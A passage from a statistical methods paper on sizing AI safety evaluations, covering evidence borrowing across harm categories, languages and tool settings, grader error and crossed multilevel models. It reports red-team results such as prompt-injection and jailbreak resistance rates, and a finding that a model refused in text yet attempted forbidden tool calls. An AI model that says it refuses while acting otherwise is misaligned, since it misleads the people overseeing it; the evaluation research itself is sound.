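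The evaluator can also choose a few alternative weights in advance and repeat the analysis with each. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) did this with four strengths of borrowing from two published sources. The estimated difference between ethnic groups moved only from −0.024 to −0.036, and its 95% interval included zero every time, so the conclusion didn't depend on the chosen strength. If the verdict for a domain is "improved" at w = 0 but not at w = 0.05, the evaluator should report that the verdict depends on the assumed similarity.

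## Are safety effects similar across harm categories, languages and tools?

Borrowing at full strength assumes that the gap between two domains' safety effects has a variance of only about 0.057. Published results come close to this for some groups of languages but not for harm categories. Results on tools suggest that chat and tool use should not share evidence at all. Almost all of these results come from models or test sets with failure rates far above the 1% in the running example.

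### Similar rates are not similar effects

Most published safety tables list unsafe rates only for finished models, so an evaluator cannot use them to calculate how much tuning helped.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) tested seven small open models on 313 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into seven other languages. They counted unsafe responses before and after MPO, a form of preference training that uses a model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. Qwen2-0.5B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 63% to 30% in Chinese and from 48% to 29% in Hebrew. The safety effects were therefore different, at 1.39 for Chinese and 0.82 for Hebrew, although the rates after training were almost the same.

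Two languages can also have the same safety effect but different unsafe rates after training. Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 12.5% to 2.6% in Japanese and from 31.3% to 8.0% in Bengali. The rate after training was about three times as high in Bengali as in Japanese, but the safety effect was 1.64 in both. An evaluator who paired domains by the tuned model's unsafe rates would have borrowed evidence in the first case but not in this one, and would probably have been wrong both times.

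### Languages

A second study, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), allows the same calculation for larger models. It compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies whose refusal behaviour a third party had removed. It reports unsafe rates in six languages, and the percentages are consistent with 315 requests per language.

The table below shows each model's lowest and highest safety effect, calculated from the published counts and rates. The last column estimates the variance of the gap between two languages. A standard meta-analysis formula removes the part of the effects' scatter that sampling error would produce, and the result is doubled because both languages' variation contributes to the gap. For Liang and colleagues' models, the calculation adds half a response to every count because four of the counts are zero.

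| Model | Study | Lowest effect | Highest effect | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Liang and colleagues | −0.35 (Hebrew) | 2.58 (English) | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Liang and colleagues | −0.05 (Indonesian) | 0.87 (Vietnamese) | 0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Liang and colleagues | 0.61 (Bengali) | 1.92 (Thai) | 0.29 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Liang and colleagues | 2.05 (Chinese) | 4.79 (Indonesian) | 0 |
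| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Liang and colleagues | 1.88 (Hebrew) | 3.48 (Vietnamese) | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Liang and colleagues | 1.17 (Thai) | 2.01 (Chinese, Vietnamese) | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Liang and colleagues | 0.84 (Chinese) | 1.64 (Japanese, Bengali) | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yoon and colleagues | 1.02 (Vietnamese) | 1.66 (Thai) | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yoon and colleagues | 3.01 (Vietnamese) | 3.96 (Arabic) | 0.09 |
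| Gemma-3-27B | Yoon and colleagues | 4.10 (Arabic) | 4.87 (Thai) | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yoon and colleagues | 3.29 (Korean) | 4.46 (Chinese) | 0.12 |

For eight of the eleven models, the estimated variance is at most about twice the 0.057 that full borrowing assumes, so the case for borrowing is stronger than the raw spread suggests.

A zero in the last column does not prove that the languages are alike, though. For Qwen2.5-7B, the counts are also consistent with a variance of up to about 0.37 (the 95% upper limit). Qwen2-1.5B produced so few unsafe responses after training that large differences between languages could go undetected. The true gaps may also be somewhat wider than the table suggests. The calculation treats all the counts as independent, but both versions of a model answered translations of the same requests, so the real sampling error is probably smaller than the formula assumes.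 Sampling error would then account for less of the scatter.

Bengali and Hebrew gained least in all three models with clear variation. Without those two languages, the estimated variance falls from 0.68 to 0.11 for Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.29 to 0.02 for Qwen2-0.5B, and from 0.28 to 0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is only suggestive, because dropping languages after seeing the results makes any group look more alike. Some independent support comes from Liang and colleagues, who found that the neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests overlap more among languages with plenty of training data than among languages with little.

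Borrowing evidence from poorly matched languages can reverse a conclusion. MPO raised the number of unsafe responses that Llama-3.2-1B gave in Hebrew from 109 to 135 out of 313. Based on the Hebrew results alone, the probability that MPO made the model safer in Hebrew is about 0.02. If an evaluator had set the discrepancy weight to 0 and borrowed from the other languages except English, where the trained model gave no unsafe responses, that probability would have risen above 0.999 and the evaluator would have declared an improvement.

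The more encouraging results from Yoon and colleagues warrant caution because their baselines are finished models with the refusal behaviour removed, not models from before safety tuning. The same edit applies in every language, which could make the effects look more uniform than real tuning would. Yoon and colleagues did train a matched pair of models with and without safety data, but they used it to measure lost helpfulness, not unsafe rates.

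Two other studies found uneven changes across languages, although neither tested safety tuning. *SEDATE* (2026) describes an intervention on neurons that several languages share. It lowered the unsafe rate in all seven languages tested. The drop was over 50 percentage points for some untuned models, but at most 14.6 points in Japanese for one tuned model. Because these drops are in percentage points, they do not show whether the log-odds ratios differed as much. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on harmless data. In two-thirds of cases, compliance with harmful requests rose more in the fine-tuning language than an English-only test showed. A developer who tunes mainly in one language should therefore expect different effects in others.

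### Harm categories

There is less evidence for harm categories, and it is less favourable. The best available counts come from *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), which compares models tuned on different principles, using 240 HarmBench requests. Both models in the table below had some safety tuning, so the table compares two kinds of tuning rather than tuned and untuned models. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and half a response is again added to each count before calculating the effects.

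| Category | Cases | Unsafe, "generic" model | Unsafe, "virtuous" model | Effect of choosing "virtuous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 11 | 2 | 1.78 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 5 | 1 | 1.38 |
| General harm | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 15 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 6 | 11 | −0.68 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 1 | −1.15 |

The "virtuous" model was safer overall, with 9.6% unsafe responses against 15.8%, but it gave nearly twice as many unsafe responses to requests for misinformation. The estimated variance of the gap between two categories is 1.24, more than twenty times the value assumed under full borrowing. With so few cases, chance alone would produce this much variation about 7% of the time, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a large variance is consistent with OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant, where an update improved the self-harm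 score but made the score for sexual content involving minors much worse.

Larger comparisons mostly show effects in the same direction but of different sizes. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was safer than the earlier o3 in all four categories tested. The gains were largest for openly malicious requests in three of the categories and for possibly legitimate requests about illicit activities. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that extra safety training made a small open model more robust overall but left it disproportionately vulnerable in some harm categories.

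Newer system cards fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six tested areas of safety for users under 18, and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra also generally improved on requests that combine text and images, although its score for hateful content fell slightly, a change that was not statistically significant. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in long conversations about harmful topics but failed less often on election integrity.

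OpenAI also gives two pairs of figures that are precise enough for a rough calculation. Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, up from 96.23%. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59%. The odds of failure therefore fell by a factor of 18.6 for prompt injections and 7.5 for cyber requests. Both improvements are large, but they differ by a factor of 2.5, more than the roughly 1.6 that full borrowing allows. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because prompts built to defeat earlier models could inflate the gain more in one category than another.

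At least one harm category, copyright, seems to respond very little to ordinary safety tuning. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) leaves out HarmBench's copyright requests because even large, fully safety-trained models did badly on them. The study's design suits this question well because it tunes a model on one type of harm and then tests it on types absent from the tuning data. But with 240 cases across six categories, it can detect only large differences.

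The small size of public test sets is a general problem here:

| Test set | Domains | Cases per domain |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 10 harm categories | 10 on average |
| HarmBench, without copyright | 6 harm categories | 18 to 54 |
| XSafety | 14 safety issues, each in 10 languages | 200 |
| Liang and colleagues | 8 languages | 313 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 6 languages | 315 |

XSafety, which *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses as training data, is the only one in this list that covers combinations of category and language. At the running example's unsafe rates of 1% and 0.5%, its 200 cases would produce about two unsafe responses from the baseline and one from the tuned model. The language results above are informative only because small models fail so often. For Qwen2-0.5B, 313 cases per language are enough to measure the gap between two languages with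 a sampling variance of about 0.06. At the running example's rates, the same precision takes more than 10,000 cases per model.

### Chat and tools

Many studies have found that models become less safe when they can use tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that a model refused 58% of 400 harmful requests in an ordinary chat but only 3% when the input also contained an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found no violations in text-only chat but violation rates of up to 85% for the same prompts with tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text also became less safe with tools on three benchmarks.

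These differences in rates do not necessarily mean that tuning has a different effect. If tools multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by the same factor for the baseline and the tuned model, that factor would cancel and the safety effect would be the same as in chat.

Whether this is plausible depends on the baseline. A model with no safety training complies with nearly everything in chat, so tools can hardly make it worse. *Tool Specifications Matter* reports that a tuned model refused 58% of requests in chat and 3% with tools. If the untrained model refused 2% in both settings, and every request not refused counts as unsafe, the safety effect is 4.2 in chat and 0.4 with tools. A discrepancy weight would have to be at least 0.34 to allow for a gap that large, and borrowing saves very little at that weight. If the baseline is last month's release, which already had extensive safety training,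 tools might weaken both models equally, and the effects could be similar.

Research on models' internal workings suggests that tools change the refusal mechanism as well as the rate. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still recognise harmful requests when a tool is present but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before the model is told to use it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that the internal signal behind refusals in chat was weaker in four of them when they chose actions. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe tool calls in four of the five models. Tuning that works by strengthening this signal would therefore probably help less with tools than in chat.

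No one has published rates for a baseline and a tuned model on the same requests, both in chat and with tools. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest, and it found improvements in both chat and agentic tasks, but it used different cases for each. Until someone publishes those rates, evaluators have no good reason to use chat results in place of tool results.

### How grader error changes the comparison

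All of these figures depend on automated graders, whose mistakes can make domains look more different or more alike than they are. The table below shows the effect of such mistakes in one language of the running example, where the true unsafe rates are 1% and 0.5%.

| Grader's errors in this language | Measured baseline rate | Measured tuned rate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% | 0.70 |
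| Misses half the unsafe responses of both models | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.70 |
| Misses half the tuned model's unsafe responses | 1% | 0.25% | 1.39 |
| Misses half the baseline's unsafe responses | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Wrongly flags 1% of safe responses | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.29 |

If the grader misses half the unsafe responses of both models, the measured unsafe rates for that language are half the true ones, but the safety effect hardly changes. This is another advantage of sharing effects rather than rates. However, the evaluator has half as many unsafe responses to count and so needs about 7,700 cases per model instead of 3,830.

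Grader errors are much worse when they differ between the two models. Safety tuning often changes the style of a model's answers, so a grader could easily miss a larger share of one model's unsafe responses than of the other's. In the table, this difference is enough to double the apparent effect or remove it.

False alarms distort the measured effect most when unsafe responses are rare. In the running example, flagging just 1% of safe responses as unsafe cuts the measured effect from 0.70 to 0.29. In a domain where tuning did nothing, the measured effect would still be 0, so the gap between the two domains would shrink from 0.70 to 0.29, making them look like good candidates for borrowing. False alarms can also create a gap between domains with the same true effect. In a domain where the unsafe rate fell from 10% to 5.2%, the true effect would also be 0.70, but the same false alarms would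 lower the measured effect only to 0.62.

Real graders make errors of this size. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same responses from two Llama models and compared their verdicts with labels from a human annotator, who judged 48 of 1,040 responses harmful. The next table shows the running example with the error rates of four of these graders, assuming the same rates for both models.

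| Grader | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Measured effect (true value 0.70) | Cases per model needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 21 of 48 | 6 of 992 | 0.28 | about 16,300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 of 48 | 20 of 992 | 0.17 | about 15,500 |
| Refusal phrases | 7 of 48 | 27 of 992 | 0.13 | about 23,400 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 of 48 | 45 of 992 | 0.03 | over 400,000 |

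The HarmBench classifier missed nearly half of the harmful responses but distorts the effect least, because it raised few false alarms. The evaluation needs at least four times the 3,830 cases originally planned, whichever grader the evaluator picks. Borrowing evidence from similar domains could easily save fewer cases than this increase adds.

The assumption of equal error rates for both models is also too optimistic. By the human labels, 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's were harmful. The log-odds ratio for moving from Llama-2 to Llama-3 is therefore −0.18, where a negative value means more harmful responses. On the same responses, the ratio is +0.86 by the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, a large improvement, and −0.84 by OpenAI Moderation's, a large deterioration. By the other six graders' verdicts, the two models' rates are within one percentage point of each other.

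The errors were also concentrated in particular harm categories. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category, and 23 of its 35 misses were of this type. Most of the Llama-3 responses it wrongly flagged as harmful were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs or other weapons. If an evaluator used either grader to compare misinformation with weapons, part of the measured difference would come from the grader's errors. The human labels are also open to dispute, because they come from one annotator and the line between harmful and harmless is partly a matter of definition.

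Tools add another kind of grading error, because a model can refuse a request in text and still attempt the forbidden action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when prompts encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of the 266 interactions in which it refused in text. A grader that reads only the text would mark all 266 as safe. Graders made for tool use also make errors. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that can open web pages, the automated grader agreed with a human on 86% of 400 responses.

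Almost nothing is known about whether graders recognise harm equally well across languages. Yoon and colleagues compared a grader with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese and found about the same agreement in all three languages, but the grader was judging which of two answers was more helpful.

### Correcting the grades

If the evaluator knows how often the grader errs, the correction is simple. Let t be the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, and m the measured unsafe rate. The true rate r is then

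$$r=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

Estimating t and f requires people to label some of the responses. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, point out that this correction becomes unstable with few human labels. They instead estimate r, t and f together, restricting t and f to ranges that the labelled responses make plausible. For graders whose accuracy varies, they also have a version that divides the responses into groups, by default according to the grader's confidence, and estimates separate error rates for each group. This version lowered the mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the best alternative. An evaluator could use domains as the groups.

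Low unsafe rates make this difficult. A random sample of 500 baseline responses contains about five unsafe ones. If the grader flags four of them, the 95% interval for t runs from 36% to 96%. If it flags none of the 495 safe responses, f could still be as high as 0.6%, which is more than the tuned model's unsafe rate. The evaluator would need such a sample for both models in every domain, because the grader's errors can differ between models and domains.

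*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human labels an evaluation needs if an automated grader scores every response and people label a random sample. The number can't fall below n(1 − R²), where n is the number of labels needed without a grader and R² measures how well the grader predicts human labels. With Llama Guard 3's error rates and a true unsafe rate of 1%, R² is about 0.29, so people would have to label at least 2,700 of the 3,830 baseline responses. Arawjo recommends this kind of correction only when R² is at least about 0.4. The software in that study accepts as few as 15 human labels, but at an unsafe rate of 1%, 15 random responses have an 86% chance of including no unsafe ones.

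Reading every flagged response takes much less work. With Llama Guard 3's error rates, 3,830 cases per model would produce about 207 flagged responses from the two models together. A person who checks all of them removes the false alarms, and the measured effect returns to 0.70, provided that the grader misses the same share of each model's unsafe responses. Kim's method also allows more human labels where the grader is less reliable, and checking every flagged response is an extreme version of this. To find what the grader missed, the evaluator still needs to check a sample of the responses it passed as safe, preferably those where its confidence was lowest.

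### Which domains can be treated as alike

We can use the variances estimated above to calculate sample sizes for seven domains with the unsafe rates of the running example. These sample sizes assume accurate grading.

| Domains | Plausible variance of the gap | Cases per model in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with plenty of training data, same requests translated | up to 0.12 | about 600 to 670 |
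| A mix that includes languages with less training data | 0.3 to 0.7 | about 900 to 1,700 |
| Harm categories | about 1.2, very uncertain | about 2,500 |
| Chat and tool use | unknown, possibly very large | about 3,830 (no borrowing) |

The evidence supports something close to full borrowing only in the first row, for languages such as English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Even there, an evaluator should first check that developers tuned the model in more than one language and that the grader works equally well in each. Bengali and Hebrew should not get a weight of 0 with the others. The second row still offers a large saving, but its variance describes a typical gap, and the gap for Hebrew in Llama-3.2-1B was not typical.

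Borrowing a moderate amount of evidence between two harm categories may be reasonable when the same type of tuning covers both, but no published pair has enough cases to justify treating the two as alike. Misinformation and copyright look like particularly poor matches for the other categories. Similar-sounding categories such as fraud and phishing might be much closer than the average pair, but no published results appear to test this.

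There also seem to be no usable figures on how similar effects are between two tool settings, such as a web browser and a code editor, or on whether an effect in one harm category carries over from English to another language. The language results come from models with unsafe rates mostly between 3% and 60% before tuning, or from models with their refusals removed. The few failures that remain in a model with a 1% unsafe rate may be unusual cases that respond differently to tuning, so even the first row of the table is an extrapolation for the models that evaluators most want to test.

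## What happens with fifty or a hundred domains

The examples in the 2022 paper have three or seven subgroups, but a safety evaluation can easily have many more domains. Ten harm categories in ten languages make 100, and XSafety's 14 safety issues in ten languages make 140. With that many domains, the sample-size formula fails because it sharply cuts the number of cases even when the evaluator says that no two domains are related.

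### Savings from unrelated domains

Setting every discrepancy weight to 1 should switch borrowing off. Zheng and colleagues describe this setting as "no borrowing", and with two subgroups it very nearly is. In an example in their supplement, the two subgroups need 52.6 and 18.2 patients with weights of 1, against 53.2 and 18.4 when sized separately. The running example, which needs about 3,830 cases per model in each domain without borrowing, shows what happens as the number of domains grows:

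| Domains, all declared unrelated | Cases per model in each domain | Graded responses in total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 3,670 | 51,400 |
| 50 | about 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 100 | about 1,175 | 235,000 |
| 140 | about 316 | 88,500 |

The totals make no sense, because an evaluator with 50 domains could add 50 more, unrelated to the first 50 and to each other, and grade fewer responses in total than before. With 140 domains, the tuned model would give only one or two unsafe responses in each.

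With 100 domains, the sizes are so small that about 70% of the evidence for each verdict comes from the other 99. Suppose tuning achieves the target effect in 99 domains, and each model gives 12 unsafe responses in the hundredth. The posterior probability that tuning helped in the hundredth domain is then 0.945, almost enough to declare an improvement, even though the evaluator had called that domain unrelated to the rest.

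### Why the gaps don't average away

The formula builds a separate prior for fraud from each of the other domains and then averages these priors. With K domains and equal synthesis weights, the variance of the combined prior is

$$\frac{s^2+v}{K-1}$$

where s² is the sampling variance in each other domain and v is the variance that the discrepancy weight adds. This is the right variance for an average of K − 1 independent errors. The sampling errors are independent, because each domain has its own cases, but the gaps between domains are not. The gap between fraud and phishing contains the fraud effect, and so does the gap between fraud and weapons. If tuning works unusually badly for fraud, the fraud effect will be below nearly all the others, and averaging over more domains can't remove that difference.

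To see how much uncertainty remains, suppose that the effects scatter around a common mean with variance t. The gap between any two domains then has variance 2t, since both of them scatter. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* uses the same expression, plus sampling error, to predict the effect in one clinical trial from the effect in another. A gap variance of 11, the value for unrelated domains, therefore means that t is 5.5. If the evaluator predicts the fraud effect from the average of the other K − 1 estimates, the variance of the prediction is

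$$t+\frac{t+s^2}{K-1}$$

Adding domains shrinks the second term but not the first, which is the scatter of fraud itself, so the variance can never fall below t. With t at 5.5, the other domains contribute a precision of at most 0.18, and each domain needs about 3,780 cases per model whether there are 7 domains or 140.

The common mean is only a convenience here. If every pair of domains has the same gap variance, any two gaps that share a domain must have a correlation of 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that number never exceeds two. So all the other domains together are worth at most twice as much as one of them whose effect is known exactly. In the running example, the limit is about 55 cases per model at w =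 1, 525 at w = 0.1 and 10,700 at w = 0.

Medical statisticians already work with limits of this kind. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) discusses earlier trials in ulcerative colitis with 363 subjects in total. Given a typical amount of variation between trials, data from those 363 subjects could provide at most as much information as 23 subjects in a new trial.

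The next table applies the corrected variance to the running example, with the same weight for every pair.

| w | 100 domains, published formula | 100 domains, corrected | 7 domains, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 36 | about 56 | about 765 |
| 0.05 | about 38 | about 2,840 | about 3,010 |
| 0.1 | about 42 | about 3,310 | about 3,390 |
| 0.3 | about 63 | about 3,650 | about 3,680 |
| 1 | about 1,175 | about 3,780 | about 3,780 |

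The published formula already overstates the saving with seven domains. At w = 0.1 it gives about 2,410 cases, a saving of 37%, but the corrected saving is 11%. The correction also raises the sizes worked out earlier for real groups of seven domains. Languages with plenty of training data need about 765 to 1,160 cases per model instead of 600 to 670. A mix that includes languages with less training data needs about 2,300 to 3,120 instead of 900 to 1,700, and harm categories need about 3,410 instead of 2,500.

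The saving is still large only when the domains are nearly alike. With 100 domains at w = 0, even the corrected formula requires just 56 cases per domain, and in most domains the tuned model would give no unsafe responses. With so few cases in each, the evaluator is effectively measuring one average effect and assigning it to every domain.

### Partial remedies

Zheng and colleagues recommend setting the constant c₀ well below the size of the discrepancy weights. This concentrates the prior on the closest domains, which was also the aim in *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial*. Suppose each of 100 domains has nine close neighbours (the same harm category in other languages) with a weight of 0.1, and 90 more distant domains with a weight of 0.3. At the paper's c₀ of 0.05, the distant domains together still supply 67% of the prior because there are so many of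 them, and the formula gives about 100 cases per domain. At 0.01, the nine neighbours supply nearly all of the prior, and the formula gives about 1,760. That is much better but still too low, because the nine gaps all contain the same domain's effect. Correcting for this gives about 3,370. Changing c₀ has no effect when all the discrepancy weights are equal.

A wider "unrelated" component also helps. Whitehead and colleagues use Gamma(1.01, 1.01), which raises the added variance at w = 1 from 11 to 101. The formula then gives about 3,530 cases per domain for 100 unrelated domains. But if the evaluator also tests each domain under ten tool settings, there are 1,000 domains, and the figure falls to about 850. The problem also remains at lower weights. At w = 0.1, 100 domains would need only about 970 cases each.

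The repair by Whitehead and colleagues, which adds precisions, doesn't remove the problem, because the sum also treats each domain as a separate source of information. They acknowledge assuming independent sources and consider this reasonable when the earlier trials had different patients. But the gaps are correlated even when no two domains share any cases. They adapted their method from one for dependent sources in Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), whose results are quite sensitive to the dependence.

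An evaluator who wants to keep the pairwise weights can put the missing correlations back. The weights already imply them. For a borrowing domain k, the variance of the combined prior becomes

$$\sum_q\sum_r p_{qk}\,p_{rk}\,\frac{v_{qk}+v_{rk}-v_{qr}}{2}+\sum_q p_{qk}^2\,s_q^2$$

where q and r both run over the other domains, and v_qr is zero when q and r are the same domain. The evaluator can still solve for all the sizes at once with Newton's method. However, 100 domains have 4,950 pairs, far more than any expert could judge consistently one by one.

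### A model with categories, languages and tools

These domains have a structure that makes most of the pairwise judgments unnecessary. Each domain is a combination of a harm category, a language and perhaps a tool setting, so the evaluator can model the safety effect as a sum of terms for each:

$$\theta_{hlm}=\mu+A_h+B_l+C_m+D_{hl}+E_{hm}+F_{lm}+G_{hlm}$$

Here μ is the average effect of tuning, and A, B and C are the departures from it for harm category h, language l and tool setting m. D, E and F are interactions between pairs of these factors, which allow a combination's effect to differ from what the separate departures would predict, and G is the interaction among all three. The terms of each type come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the model estimates that distribution's variance from the results. Each domain keeps its own baseline unsafe rate. Statisticians call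 this a crossed multilevel model.

For fraud in Hindi, tested only in chat, results for fraud in other languages help estimate the fraud term, and results for other harms in Hindi help estimate the Hindi term. No other domain provides direct evidence about the interaction between fraud and Hindi, so the variance of that interaction replaces t as the lower limit on uncertainty.

This can be a big improvement over a single common mean. If harm categories differ as much as the HarmBench counts suggested, with a gap variance of about 1.2, the single-mean model saves only about 13% with 100 domains. The crossed model estimates the differences between categories separately, so they no longer count towards the limit. For ten categories in ten languages, the variance of the prior for one domain is

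$$\tau^2+\frac{19}{81}\left(\tau^2+s^2\right)$$

where τ² is the interaction variance. The fraction is the cost of estimating the category and language terms from the other 99 domains, with no assumption about how much categories or languages differ. In the running example this gives:

| Interaction variance | Odds ratio differs from what category and language predict by up to | Cases per model in each domain | Saving |
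|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | a factor of 1.4 | about 990 | 74% |
| 0.1 | a factor of 1.9 | about 1,940 | 49% |
| 0.3 | a factor of 2.9 | about 3,060 | 20% |

The outcome depends heavily on the interaction variance, and there seem to be no published figures for it in safety tuning. Having many domains makes it easier to estimate. With 1,000 cases per model in each of 100 domains, an evaluator could estimate a small interaction variance with a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.3 but not from 0.1. With seven domains and one common mean, the standard error for a similarly small variance would be about 0.19, so the evaluator would have to rely much more on the prior.

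Tools seem to change how refusal works, so the tool term and its interactions could be large, and two or three tool settings are too few to estimate their variance well. An evaluator could reasonably fit separate models for chat and tool use, but then neither model could use evidence from the other.

### Multilevel models in AI evaluation

Evaluators already use multilevel models to analyse results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute. In its main examples, test questions are nested within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The multilevel model pulls the estimate for each benchmark towards the average for its domain.

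A nested model would only partly fit a safety evaluation. If languages are nested within harm categories, the estimate for fraud in Hindi uses results for fraud in other languages but not for other harms in Hindi, so the nested model would miss a general weakness in Hindi. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It treats top-level domains such as law and coding as independent and shares evidence only between subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. It also uses a range of priors instead of one and reports how far the conclusions vary across that range, which would be useful for an interaction variance that nobody has measured.

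The last example from Luettgau and colleagues is closer to a crossed model. They collected 11,650 results from four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Their analysis has separate terms for the model, the difficulty level and the individual task, and lets the benefit of extra reasoning vary with both model and difficulty. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1, so they used a distribution that gives each task its own rate. Red-team prompts may need the same treatment, because a few of them cause most of the failures.

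An evaluator should check the framework's priors before using them. In the simplest example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% probability on values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The model's accuracy was 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of 1.8 on that scale. The 8,025 responses in that example easily outweighed the prior, but ten unsafe responses in a safety domain would not. Applied to safety effects, this prior would usually imply even more similarity between domains than w = 0 does. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the framework's priors non-informative, which is wrong for this one.

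The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published similar work in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Safety evaluators nearly always want the second, since attackers will not limit themselves to the test prompts. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, multilevel statistical models could estimate this broader accuracy more precisely than simple averages. The gain depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

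Like Wang's analysis of evaluation noise, the NIST study separates differences between questions from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one task, the models' accuracy varied more between questions than on the other, but they answered each question more consistently. But NIST's statistical models describe accuracy, so an evaluator would have to add a term for the effect of tuning and let that effect vary by domain.

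The biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did model an effect that varies across tasks. Its 153 participants attempted five laboratory tasks, and too few finished for comparisons of individual tasks to show much. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted four models, with and without pooling across tasks, and used cross-validation to choose one that pools partially. This model also allows for differences in participants' skill, much as a safety model could allow for families of similar prompts. It estimated that AI help would multiply the success rate on a new, similar task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Part of the interval's width comes from variation between tasks, which more participants would not remove.

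### Finding the sizes by simulation

The biology researchers chose the number of participants using a standard test for two proportions, not the pooled model. They simulated success rates from pilot data and expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. A more sophisticated model would not have made up for such inaccurate starting estimates.

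For a crossed safety evaluation, the evaluator can take a starting size from the table above and follow the same simulation steps as for seven domains, with two changes. Each simulation first draws category, language and interaction terms from their assumed distributions, and the analysis fits the crossed model. The evaluator should repeat this for several interaction variances and baseline rates, and choose a size that works across the plausible range. Even with 990 cases per domain, the tuned model has about a 50% chance of giving no unsafe responses in at least one of the 100 domains, so the fitted model still has to use the counts directly.

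If one fit takes a minute, 5,000 simulated evaluations take about three and a half days on one machine, or a few hours on twenty machines. The evaluator can use the normal approximation to rule out sizes that are clearly too small, then run the full model only on the few that remain.

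## Error rates when dissimilar domains share evidence

The similarity weights may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator treats seven domains as alike, but tuning has no effect in one of them. The evaluator will then have about a 65% chance of declaring that domain improved, instead of the intended 5%.

### One exception among seven domains

In the running example with w = 0, each domain gets about 600 cases per model. Tuning halves the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% in six domains and leaves it at 1% in the seventh. The error rate for the seventh domain follows in four steps:

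1. The six improved domains have an average estimated effect of 0.698. They give the seventh domain a prior centred on that value, with a precision of 10.71.
2. In the seventh domain, each model gives about six unsafe responses. These results have a precision of 2.95 and an average estimated effect of 0. The posterior precision is 13.66, and 78% of it comes from the other domains.
3. The posterior mean is therefore, on average, (10.71 × 0.698 + 2.95 × 0) / 13.66 = 0.547.
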